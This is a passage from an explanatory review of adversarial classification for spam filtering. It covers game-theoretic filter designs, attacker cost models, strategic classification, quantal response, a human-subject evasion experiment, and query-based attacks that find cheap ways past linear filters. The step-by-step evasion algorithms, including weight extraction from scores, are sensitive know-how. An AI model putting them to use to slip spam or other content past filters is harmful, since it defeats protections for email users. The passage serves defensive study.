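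One remedy was to replace each class of features with a single feature that records whether any member of the class is present. On the Enron data this often did better than Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 classifiers, but it did relatively poorly on another email dataset. A second method, a Stackelberg game with a separate attacker for each spam email, had much lower error than the alternatives in every case. In these tests, the simulated spammers' cost was counted per changed word and had a fixed limit, as the second method assumes, while Brückner and Scheffer had designed their classifiers for a cost based on squared distance. This mismatch may explain part of the gap, although the methods also differ in other ways.

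The new function is unrealistic in a different way, because it assigns zero cost to every swap within a class. The attacker could rewrite a whole email in misspelled words at no cost, though the misspellings would presumably put off some buyers. The designer also has to decide which words belong in the same class. If words that differ by up to two letters count as equivalent, "sale" can become "safe" at no cost. The product name still needs its own weight.

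### Can past email show how costly changes are?

Even if the form of the cost function is right, the designer still needs a value for ρ_A, which weighs the cost of changes against the gain from a lower score. In 2012, Brückner and colleagues tested whether a designer can estimate it from old email. They reasoned that spammers had already adapted during the period the data covered, so the right value should give better performance on slightly newer emails.

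They used four collections of between 75,496 and 169,612 emails, sorted by date, and divided each one into three parts:

1. The oldest 2,000 emails were for training.
2. The next 2,000 were held out for choosing the constants.
3. All later emails were for testing.

They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails at random from the first part and used them to train game versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine. They then drew another 400 emails from the held-out part and ran a grid search, trying many combinations of ρ_A and the defender's constant, ρ_D, and selecting the one under which the held-out labels were most likely. They repeated the procedure ten times for each collection and compared the selected values with those that would have worked best on the test emails.

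ρ_A had almost no effect on performance on the held-out emails. Both constants had a much stronger effect on the later test emails, so the choice mattered, but the held-out emails gave almost no guidance on how to make it. The defender's constant was easier. For any fixed ρ_A, the held-out emails led to a value of ρ_D close to the best one in all four collections.

Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ_A is difficult to estimate for spam without labelled emails from the period in which the filter will run, or some other knowledge about the senders. Even the most recent training emails were too different from the test emails. For all remaining experiments, they fixed ρ_A at 8 for the logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine, the values that generally did best on the held-out emails across a wide range of ρ_D. They used the same procedure to set a limit of K = 25 deleted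 words per email for the worst-case classifier of Globerson and Roweis.

The held-out emails may have covered too short a period for spammers to adapt much. The largest collection covers almost three years, so if its emails were spread evenly, 2,000 of them would span less than two weeks. A longer held-out period might have given a clearer answer, but the designer would have had to wait for it while spammers kept adapting.

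The game also needs labelled emails from the period of use, which weakens the case for it, because a provider that has such emails can retrain an ordinary filter on them. Li and Vorobeychik (2014) argue that retraining is a weak solution, because spammers adapt quickly and labelling large numbers of emails is expensive. These are good reasons to anticipate the attacker, but they apply equally to the labelled emails needed to set ρ_A.

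Still, the fixed values worked reasonably well. Brückner and colleagues split the later emails of each collection into 20 consecutive periods, 80 in all, and compared the classifiers in each. The game version of the support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 periods and significantly worse in 2. A provider could therefore have benefited from a rough value without knowing the true one, at least on these collections and with only 400 training emails. The advantage shrank with more training emails.

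### Filters that tolerate a wrong cost function

Later work tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker's costs. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes a method that works with any classifier. The defender trains a filter, computes how an attacker would disguise each spam email, adds the disguised versions to the training set as spam and retrains, repeating these steps until no new disguises appear. This usually took 5 to 20 rounds.

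In one test on the Enron emails, the defender assumed that costs rise exponentially with distance, but the simulated attacker's costs rose with the square of the distance. The retrained filter still performed well, but the defender's error was mild. Both functions increase with the same distance, so they rank all possible changes to an email in the same order and differ only in how steeply the cost rises.

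A more serious error is to get the order of the costs wrong, as when a misspelling is easy for the spammer but hard in the defender's model. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of error by letting the attacker swap equivalent words while the defender still assumed exponential costs. They concluded that their method is robust to a wrong cost function. In 2018 Li and Vorobeychik likewise reported "considerable robustness" to several wrong models of the attacker, but noted that the defender still needs some model to generate the disguised emails.

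These findings are compatible with the worked example, in which a twofold error about the gain made Dalvi and colleagues' filter fail. Their filter rules out the possibility that the spammer will send the original version of any email the spammer is predicted to disguise, while the retraining method adds disguised emails to the training data but keeps the originals. If the spammer's costs are higher than expected and the spammer sends the original, the retrained filter has still learned from it.

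An incorrect cost function is therefore a serious objection to a filter designed around one exact response from the attacker, but a weaker objection to one trained on many versions of each email. The evidence that some filters tolerate such errors comes from simulations in which the designers chose both the true costs and the mistaken ones, and it dates from after the period when providers might have adopted the early games.

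### Strategic classification

Economists and computer scientists now study a closely related problem called strategic classification, in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan or a school place. Vorobeychik notes that it has essentially the same mathematical structure as adversarial machine learning, despite the different motivation, so its methods could in principle help when the attacker's costs are unknown.

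Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, suggest measuring the cost as lost revenue. If v(x) is what message x earns when it is delivered, changing it to x′ costs

max{0, v(x) − v(x′)}

Defining the cost of a change as the value the message loses handles both hard cases. Writing "disc0unt" costs the attacker almost nothing because the message still sells, while deleting the product name may cost the message's entire value. But the designer then needs to know the value of every possible message, and Kanich and colleagues could barely establish the average value for one campaign. The function also leaves out the work of rewriting, so it assigns no cost to replacing an email with a completely different one that earns as much.

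Hardt and colleagues assumed in their model that both players know the cost function, but they also tested what happens if the defender gets it wrong. They used 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and described each review by 15 features. They assigned a cost of 1 per unit to changes that would lose the spammer revenue, such as removing a web address, and 0.1 to easy changes, such as adding words. They called the exact values "rather arbitrary".

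They then gave the simulated spammers a different cost function from the one the defender assumed. A squared-distance term made up 10% or 30% of this function, and in one set of tests the vector of feature costs was at an angle of about 23 degrees to the defender's. Their classifier was more accurate than an ordinary support vector machine even with these errors and even when the spammers manipulated their inputs only slightly. However, the simulated costs were variations on the designers' guess, so the test can't measure how far that guess was from real review spammers' costs.

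Much of the recent work still assumes that the defender knows the costs. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) lets costs differ between groups of people, but the defender knows each group's cost function. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) also allows for people who really improve when they change their features. Its cost is a weighted sum over features, so each person changes the feature that moves the classifier's score most per unit of cost, as in Lowd and Meek's 2005 model.

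Knowing the cost function is not always enough either. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that, even when the costs are very simple, a type of classifier that a defender can ordinarily learn from examples may become impossible to learn once people respond to it. It then studies classifiers and costs that a fixed set of basic operations can describe, such as linear classifiers with distance-based costs.

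*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) partly relaxes the assumption. A firm makes decisions in two stages, and its first classifier affects how much it will cost people to change their features in the second stage, though the firm can't predict this effect exactly. The firm still has to know the exact costs in the first stage, and the cost still has to depend on a distance between the old and new features. The designer of a spam filter doesn't know even the first-stage costs.

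*Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) tests a method that doesn't require a known cost function. A lender decides on loans using 11 features of credit card customers, who may change those features in response. The lender tries slightly different versions of its classifier, observes the results and adjusts the classifier in the direction that reduces its losses, without needing to know why customers make the changes they do. The researchers simulated the customers' responses from a payoff and a cost that they specified. A real lender would have to observe how people respond to each version and find out who eventually defaults. An email provider using this approach would have to run several versions of its filter on live mail, give spammers time to react to each one and label enough of the resulting email to tell which version did best.

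## The assumption that the attacker responds optimally

A defender who knew the spammer's gain and every cost would still have to predict how the spammer would respond. The early games assume that the attacker is fully rational, meaning that it finds the best of all the changes open to it, judged by an objective the defender knows.

### What full rationality means

In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game, the attacker must find the global minimum of its losses plus the cost of changing its emails, so no other set of emails, however different, would give a lower total. Dalvi and colleagues likewise assume that the spammer always finds the least costly disguise that gets past the filter.

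Suppose a spam email scores 3 points above the threshold, each added word costs 1 and delivery earns 20. Adding "syntax" lowers the score by 2, adding "conference" lowers it by 1, and many other words lower it by 0.5. A fully rational spammer adds "syntax" and "conference" and keeps 18. A spammer who works from an old list adds six of the weaker words and keeps 14. The second spammer has the same goal and gets the email delivered, but isn't fully rational in the sense the games require.

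Responding optimally is also separate from skill. Someone can run a huge botnet and write persuasive advertisements without ever looking for the fewest added words that would get a message past the filter. A novice with the right program could find them at once, because in Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding game the program only has to start with the words the filter treats as most innocent. However, the program needs the filter's weights, and it is a further assumption that the attacker has them.

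A spammer can also optimize perfectly for a different objective from the one in the defender's model. The model's prediction is then wrong, just as it would be if the spammer had made a mistake.

Later work on strategic classification mostly kept the assumption. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) tried to reduce what the designer needs to know, but it still assumed exact best responses and left imperfect ones as an open question.

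### What happens if the attacker does something else

Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that standard game theory gives a player no guidance when the opponent doesn't play optimally. They thought this and the difficulty of the computations had significantly limited the theory's practical use. How much the lack of guidance matters depends on the type of game.

In a Nash model, the defender's weights are optimal only against the emails the attacker sends in equilibrium, so both sides can do worse if the attacker deviates or aims for a different equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues proved that their 2012 games have only one equilibrium if the players' constants, ρ_D and ρ_A, are large enough. With equal weights on all emails, the condition for logistic regression is ρ_D · ρ_A ≥ 1.

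They tested this condition by repeatedly running their algorithms from random starting points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product was up to 4 times too small. With larger shortfalls, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. A defender can always meet the condition by raising ρ_D, but this shrinks the filter's weights, perhaps enough to reduce accuracy.

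*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that having several equilibria is not a problem in a class of games about guarding targets. The equilibria in these games are interchangeable, so players can aim for different ones without harm. Brückner and colleagues had no such result for spam filters, so they needed the equilibrium to be unique.

In a Stackelberg model, the attacker only has to find the best response to an existing filter, not work out an equilibrium. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, Brückner and Scheffer's defender prepares for the most harmful of them. But the defender ignores responses that are slightly worse for the attacker. Suppose one disguise gives the spammer a payoff of 8 and the defender a loss of 1, while another gives the spammer 7.9 and the defender a loss of 10. The defender plans for a loss of 1, although a spammer could easily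 choose the second disguise.

A worst-case model avoids this problem because its guarantee also covers clumsy changes, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary data. If spammers delete 5 well-chosen words per email and the filter is trained to withstand 25 deletions, it spreads its weights over more words than necessary.

Expecting perfect responses can do similar harm in a Stackelberg model. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies a decision-maker who accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. It considers all populations in which nobody puts more effort into changing their score than acceptance is worth, and nobody loses acceptance when the threshold falls. Under mild conditions, the optimal threshold is highest when everyone responds perfectly. A decision-maker who wrongly expects perfect responses therefore tends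 to set the threshold too high, and qualified people have to put in more effort to reach it.

### Passive and optimizing senders compared

Brückner and colleagues measured the harm done by a wrong assumption in each direction. They acknowledged that real spammers might not play a Nash equilibrium, so they simulated both a passive sender that left its emails unchanged and a sender that altered them according to the equilibrium.

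They trained an ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, while the sender worked from a separate sample of the same size. They repeated this 100 times for each of their four email collections and reported the average F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

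| Collection | Passive sender: ordinary filter | Passive sender: Nash filter | Equilibrium sender: ordinary filter | Equilibrium sender: Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own email | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 (public) | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's email, the Nash filter's F-measure was 0.033 lower than that of a filter that did not anticipate an optimizing sender when the sender was passive, and 0.013 higher when the sender played the equilibrium strategy. If these were the only two possible senders, a provider that wanted the highest average F-measure should have chosen the Nash filter only if it thought the probability of equilibrium play was above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold was about 14%, because the Nash filter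 did almost as well as the other filter against a passive sender.

The choice of classifier also matters. For the support vector machine on the provider's email, preparing for an adaptive sender when the sender was passive lowered performance by 0.016, while failing to prepare for an adaptive sender lowered it by 0.011. On the TREC emails, the Nash version performed slightly better even against the passive sender.

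The Nash logistic regression scored almost the same on the provider's email whatever the sender did, while the ordinary version's score fell by 0.045 when the sender optimized. A provider might value that stability. But the experiment covers only two extremes, and most real spammers are probably somewhere in between, changing their emails but not optimally.

In the test on later, real emails, the Nash logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 of the 80 periods and significantly worse in 5. The simulation suggests that the ordinary version would have won if the senders had been passive. The Nash filter may also do well against rough attempts to lower the score, so the result doesn't show that spammers optimized. But it does suggest that providers had little reason to reject the 2012 filters merely because real spammers aren't fully rational.

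### An experiment with human attackers

None of these results describe how people actually try to get past a filter. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) ran what they call the first human-subject study of the question. They recruited 265 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant did one or two tasks, 482 in all.

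In each task, the participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts at rewriting it, the first five of them for practice. The new version had to get past a naive Bayes filter that used 500 words as features, and it had to stay close to the original. Participants didn't know how the filter worked. After each attempt, they learned whether it had caught the email and what they had scored. A caught email scored zero, and any other scored

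100 · e^(−1.5c)

where c was the cost of the changes. Ke and colleagues chose one of two cost functions at random for each task. One was Lowd and Meek's simple version, which counts every changed word feature, and the other was Li and Vorobeychik's, which charges nothing for replacing a word with an equivalent. Participants earned $1 per task plus 4 cents for each point of their best score.

In some tasks, the filter also reversed its verdict at random on 10% of attempts. The table gives the average scores after Ke and colleagues rescaled them to run from 10 to 100 for each email. It also gives the predictions of a behaviour model they fitted to the data.

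| | Every changed word counts | Substitutes are free | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, no noise | 24.02 | 30.06 | 26.87 |
| Participants, 10% noise | 19.98 | 20.58 | 20.29 |
| Fitted model, no noise | 28.63 | 31.61 | 29.94 |
| Fitted model, 10% noise | 20.51 | 21.08 | 20.75 |

Participants scored over 30% higher without noise, meaning the random reversal of some of the filter's verdicts. The filter caught 77% of attempts without noise and 82% with it, and the gap widened as participants gained experience. The noise may have hindered participants more than these figures suggest, because randomly reversing the verdicts of a filter that catches most attempts lets through more emails than it blocks. If the 82% counts verdicts after the reversals, the filter would have caught about 90% of those emails without them.

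A reversal raised the odds that the filter caught the next attempt by a factor of more than 20, and each earlier reversal raised them by a further factor of about 1.5. A likely reason is that most reversals let through an email that the filter would normally catch, so a participant who builds on that email starts from a bad example.

A provider could hardly copy the 10% rate, because the filter would then block one in ten of the legitimate emails it would otherwise deliver. Ke and colleagues recommend a small amount of noise and acknowledge that designers must weigh it against the loss of accuracy.

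### How participants changed the emails

Participants made nearly 48 word edits per attempt without noise and about 46 with it. They often added words amounting to more than 40% of their previous version. Fewer than 3% of edits replaced a word with a synonym, while over 45% replaced a word with one that differed by one or two characters. Some of those were coincidences, since many short words differ by only a few letters. But more than 22% of the two-character replacements were not in the dictionary, so participants were evidently misspelling words on purpose.

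These habits fit the early models poorly, since the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' games can't misspell anything.

The filter was also harder to evade when it used a larger share of an email's words as features. This agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's finding that dropping features can help an attacker. But the comparison used only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways.

Even a perfect optimizer would fail often while learning about an unknown filter, so the high failure rate is not in itself evidence of poor optimization. Two other results are stronger evidence. Participants got better at evading the filter, but the scores of the emails that got through improved little, so they didn't learn to make changes that lowered the score less. They also spent less time on the next attempt after a run of failures, when a careful optimizer might have spent more.

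### The fitted model and its limits

Ke and colleagues model the attacker's behaviour without assuming that the attacker optimizes anything. For each of the filter's 500 words, a support vector machine uses the participant's last two versions, the feedback on them and demographic data to predict whether the participant will change the word in the next attempt. If it predicts a deletion, another support vector machine predicts whether the participant will replace the deleted word.

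The predictions were over 97% accurate on held-out data, but most of the 500 words probably stay the same from one attempt to the next, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. In a better test, the model generated all the attempts itself, starting from the original email. It reproduced the effect of noise but overestimated the scores without noise by about 3 points. A designer could train a filter against such a model instead of a perfect optimizer, but this model describes only the participants and filter in the experiment.

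Ke and colleagues would have preferred to study spammers but couldn't recruit enough. They assumed that evading filters is largely manual work and knew of no general-purpose tool that automated it. But a spammer has more at stake than $5, can make far more than 20 attempts, and can reuse a successful template in millions of emails. Spammers who never get past filters presumably give up, so those who remain should be better at it than the average crowd worker. Average performance may also be the wrong measure, because one good template can do more damage than many poor ones.

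Even experts don't seem to be fully rational attackers. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) tested strategies for protecting targets against both crowd workers and security intelligence experts. The experts behaved more rationally, but a defence that allowed for human error still did better against them than one that assumed perfect rationality.

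### Why alternating responses may never settle

The results so far concern a single exchange or a fixed filter. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a game in which the two sides keep responding to each other. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and finds the best disguises against that model. The defender then adjusts the filter to those disguises. The researchers found that the spammer's model performed much like the real filter, so the spammer was not attacking a much weaker target.

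When the spammer could only add words, the game never reached an equilibrium. The defender's average payoff alternated between two values. Suppose "syntax" and "grammar" are the most innocent words in the first round:

1. The spammer adds "syntax" and "grammar" to the spam.
2. The next model learns from this spam that the two words no longer indicate legitimate mail. The spammer switches to "conference" and "seminar".
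3. The following model learns from spam that contains "conference" and "seminar" but not "syntax" and "grammar". The first pair looks innocent again, so the spammer goes back to it.

The adjusted filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. The cycle arises because each side responds only to the other's latest move, even though the spammer finds the best disguise each time. A defender who kept the spam from earlier rounds, as in the retraining method of Li and colleagues, would still have examples of both pairs of words. Adversarial training also has the open question of whether alternating updates converge.

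Jagadeesan and colleagues found a different cause of cycles. Suppose a lender accepts applicants above a threshold and retrains on the latest applications. Applicants who optimize perfectly and find the threshold worth reaching move exactly to it, which leaves a gap just below. If everyone optimizes, the lender gains nothing by lowering the threshold into that gap, and the threshold can settle.

Suppose a few applicants never change their features. Some of them are in the gap, and if the threshold is above the level that would be best without manipulation, most of those nearest the threshold are qualified. The lender lowers the threshold to accept them. The optimizers then move to the new threshold, many of them unqualified, and the lender raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable threshold exists in this setting whenever some people, but not all, fail to respond. In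 a simulated population of 100,000, the threshold swung substantially even when only 1% of people didn't respond.

Real data rarely show the gap. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which have no visible break at 620, a common cutoff for favourable loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants earned a reward if an app classified them as having a high income. Even those who knew the app's formula responded very unevenly, though they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction. Many who didn't know the formula failed to do so.

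New York's school exit exams are an exception. Before a grading reform, teachers raised students' marks to just above the cutoff, which left a clear break in the distribution of marks. The teachers knew the rule and had full control over the mark. A spammer with a copy of the filter would be in a similar position.

### Quantal response

One way to model an imperfect attacker is to assume that better options are more likely but never certain. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought this idea, called quantal response, into game theory. In its most common form, the attacker chooses option j with probability

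P(j) = exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where Uⱼ is the payoff from option j and the sum runs over all options. The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker approaches full rationality. At λ = 0, all options are equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the attacker almost always chooses the best one.

Suppose a spammer gains 20 if an email is delivered and loses 1 for each word used to disguise it. An efficient disguise takes 12 words, for a payoff of 8, and an inefficient one takes 16, for a payoff of 4. If the spammer sends the email unchanged, the filter catches it and the payoff is 0.

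| λ | Efficient disguise | Inefficient disguise | No disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

This would correct a weakness in the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, which assigns zero probability to the undisguised version of any email worth disguising. Their general formula for the probability that a spam email arrives as x′ is

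P_A(x′ | +) = Σₓ P(x | +) · P_A(x′ | x, +)

The last term is the probability that the spammer turns x into x′. It is either 0 or 1 if the spammer is fully rational, but could fall in between under quantal response. With λ at 0.25, the model would predict that 9% of such emails arrive undisguised, and the filter could still catch those.

Allowing for error may also help when the defender misjudges the attacker. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a defender who places decoys in a computer network. In all 144 scenarios where the defender misjudged the attacker, preparing for a quantal response gave results 46% to 175% better than preparing for a perfect response. The defender's best achievable result was lowest against a moderately error-prone attacker (λ near 0.5) and higher against both nearly random and nearly perfect attackers.

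However, most of the advantage came from how ties are broken. The standard model in that field assumes that an attacker who finds several targets equally attractive picks the one that suits the defender best, while a quantal response attacker is equally likely to pick any of them. Brückner and Scheffer already assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, so their filters would not gain in the same way.

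The defender also has to fit quantal response to data. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so an estimate of λ means little unless the defender knows the payoffs. A good fit can also mislead. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that without further assumptions about the errors, the general model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any one-shot game. The formula above avoids this problem by fixing the form of the errors, but that form may be wrong.

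Spam poses another difficulty because an email can be disguised in so many ways. If the example has 1,000 inefficient disguises instead of one, each with a payoff of 4, the probability of the efficient disguise at λ = 0.25 drops from 66.5% to about 0.3%. Yet the spammer is no less competent, and many of the new options may be trivial variations on the same email. A designer would have to group similar disguises before applying the formula. An alternative is MATCH, an algorithm described in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), which needs no behaviour model and limits the defender's loss when the attacker departs from the optimal choice. Nguyen and colleagues found that a fitted model of human choice could outperform MATCH if it had enough data. For a spam filter, the data would be records of how spammers responded to earlier versions.

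## What each side is assumed to know

A spammer can choose the best disguise only if they know how the filter scores emails, and a provider can predict that choice only if it knows what the spammer gains and pays. Either assumption can hold without the other, though critics often object to both at once. For example, a spammer might have a stolen copy of the filter while the provider knows nothing about the spammer's income.

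### What the attacker knows about the filter

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the attacker knows the original naive Bayes filter exactly but doesn't expect the defender to adjust it. This favours the defender, because the attacker disguises emails to evade the original filter, while the defender classifies them with the adjusted one.

In a Nash model, the attacker doesn't see the defender's choice, so it has to work out what filter the defender will choose. As Rios Insua and colleagues explain, this requires each player to know the other's payoffs as well as its own. In a Stackelberg model, the attacker sees the filter's weights, so only the defender has to know the other side's payoffs.

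Brückner and colleagues think the Stackelberg assumption is usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their security measures. Rios Insua and colleagues also write that attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never have perfect knowledge. But Rios Insua and colleagues accept perfect knowledge as a useful modeling assumption when the attacker moves second and has time to study the system.

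The main argument for assuming a fully informed attacker is caution. An informed attacker can do anything an uninformed one can, so in a zero-sum game a filter that limits the damage from an informed attacker also limits the damage from an uninformed one. This doesn't always hold in a general-sum game, where a spammer who slightly misjudges the filter may choose a disguise that harms the defender more than the spammer's optimal disguise would. Designing a filter for a fully informed attacker can also make it less accurate on ordinary email.

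### Attackers who can only send test messages

Lowd and Meek asked how much an attacker can achieve without seeing the filter. Their attacker can submit any input and observe whether the classifier flags it, which they call a membership query. A spammer can do this by opening an account with the provider, sending messages to it and checking which ones arrive. The attacker begins with one input that the classifier flags and one that it lets through, and knows its own cost function a(x). The lowest cost of getting past classifier c is

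MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all inputs x with c(x) = 0

where c(x) = 0 means that the classifier lets x through and MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The attacker's task is to find an input with this cost using a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number may grow like the square or cube of the number of features but may not, for example, double with each added feature. If the attacker can always find an input that costs at most k times the minimum, the classifiers are "k-learnable". The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find one inexpensive way past it.

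For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the search has four steps:

1. Start with the flagged input and change its features one at a time to match the accepted input. At some point the verdict changes, so the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input lies almost exactly at the threshold. Use the size of its weight as the unit for measuring all the others.
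3. Move the input one unit away from the threshold. For every other feature, find how far it has to move before the verdict changes. If one feature has to move 4 units, its weight is 1/4. If another has to move half a unit, its weight is 2.
4. Return to the ideal input and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, just far enough to get through.

The resulting cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and the attacker can make ε as small as it likes. Greater precision requires few extra queries, because each halving doubles the precision.

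Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, so the attacker can't change a feature gradually. A word with a small weight changes the verdict only if the rest of the email scores very close to the threshold. Finding such an email can mean finding a set of words whose weights add up to an exact total, a hard problem called subset sum. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

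But a spammer doesn't need to know every word's weight. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts with an email that gets through the filter and lists how it differs from the email the spammer would most like to send. It undoes any single change that isn't needed to get through, then looks for two changes it can replace with one. For example, it might replace the added words "seminar" and "agenda" with "syntax". It stops when any such step would get the email blocked.

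If the attacker counts every change equally, the algorithm finds an email with at most twice the minimum number of changes. An email with more than that must contain two changes that have less combined effect than one change in the best email. The algorithm would not have stopped there, because it could still replace those two changes with that one. Lowd and Meek did not prove this bound for attackers who weight words differently.

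### A test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only words that were on a list or in its two starting emails. It ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table gives the median results.

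| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
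| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The worst result had only 1.5 times the minimum cost. The table leaves out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search failed at the first step, because no exchange of words between the two starting emails changed the classification. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of emails.

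Kanich and colleagues cite a price of just under $80 per million emails. At that price, 25,000 test messages would cost about $2, and 261,000 would cost about $21. A spammer could recover that money by using a template for millions of emails.

The bulk price understates the difficulty, however, because a provider may notice thousands of nearly identical messages going to one account. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) treat the provider's suspicion as a second burden on the attacker. They note that spammers reduce it by opening more accounts or sending more slowly, which takes more resources. Slower testing also gives the provider time to retrain the filter, and Lowd and Meek did not settle whether what a spammer learns one day would be useful the next.

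If the provider retrains on the spammer's test messages and labels all of them as spam, including the ones that resemble legitimate mail, the new filter may produce many false positives. Nelson and colleagues point out that a spammer could cause this deliberately.

### Beyond linear filters

Nelson and colleagues also extended the theory to what they call convex-inducing classifiers, for which either the flagged inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so does a detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

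The number of queries the attacker needs depends heavily on which side is convex. Let D be the number of features and L = log(1/ε), and suppose the attacker's cost is the sum of the changes to all features. If the flagged side is convex, on the order of L + √L · D queries are enough. If the accepted side is convex, the best algorithm known in 2010 needed on the order of D⁵ queries.

With 1,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, that is a few thousand queries in the first case and 10¹⁵ in the second. At the price above, 10¹⁵ emails would cost about $80 billion. Both query counts grow polynomially with the number of features, so a spammer may be unable to afford a search that is provably "efficient". These results also assume that features can take any value. For features that are only present or absent, Nelson and colleagues knew of no result beyond Lowd and Meek's for linear filters.

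The attack is much easier if the attacker sees the score of each test message and not just the verdict. The attacker can then use D + 1 queries to solve for all the weights of a linear filter over D words. For 1,000 words, that is 1,001 messages.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider an attacker who learns from the filter's verdicts on ordinary emails, without designing queries. They prove that if the defender can efficiently learn a good classifier of a certain type, the attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it. The attacker can use the same learning method, and its task is easier in one respect because a classifier of that type, the filter itself, fits the verdicts perfectly. In their tests on the Enron emails, the support vector machine was easier to copy than naive Bayes because it was the better learning method.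 However, the theorem applies to the copy's accuracy on ordinary emails, and a spammer cares most about unusual ones that lie just below the threshold.

The defender can make its filter harder to copy by switching at random between two filters. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of emails and the defender uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of emails. With 10% disagreement and equal use, that is 5%. But two accurate filters rarely disagree, so the protection is greatest when at least one of them is poor. Vorobeychik and Li found that not randomizing was typically best against indiscriminate attacks, which arguably include most bulk spam.

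Keeping a simple filter secret protects it mainly by making the spammer spend time and send test messages. If the spammer can easily do both, a Stackelberg model, which assumes the spammer knows the filter, is less unrealistic than it seems for an unpublished filter.

### What the defender knows about the attacker

A provider can't test what a spammer would do for different sums of money, so Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that a defender can know the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, even in a game where the attacker has full information about the filter. They add that solutions based on single estimates of those payoffs and beliefs may change sharply when the estimates are slightly wrong.

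Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, which advises only the defender and treats the attack as a random event. The defender describes its uncertainty about the attacker with probability distributions and uses them to forecast what the attacker will do. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, apply the method to the game of Dalvi and colleagues:

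1. The defender chooses distributions for the spammer's gain, the cost of each change and the spammer's own estimate of how likely the filter is to catch each version of the email.
2. A program draws one value from each distribution and calculates the best attack for a spammer with those values.
3. After many draws, the share in which the spammer turns email x into x′ serves as the probability of that change.
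4. The defender uses these probabilities to calculate how likely an incoming email is to be spam, and applies the usual decision rule.

The third step gives the term P_A(x′ | x, +) in Dalvi and colleagues' formula. Here the spammer optimizes, and the term reflects the defender's uncertainty about what the spammer wants, whereas in quantal response it allows for the spammer's mistakes.

### A numerical example

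Suppose that if no spam were disguised, 100,000 emails would include 40 copies of a spam message and 1 legitimate email with the same words. The spammer can get the message through by adding 12 innocent words, at a cost of 1 each. Even without any disguised spam, the 100,000 emails would include 10 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones with the same words as this longer version. The filter flags a version if the odds of spam are better than 5.5 to 1, so it would ordinarily flag the original, at 40 to 1, and deliver the longer one, at 5 to 1.

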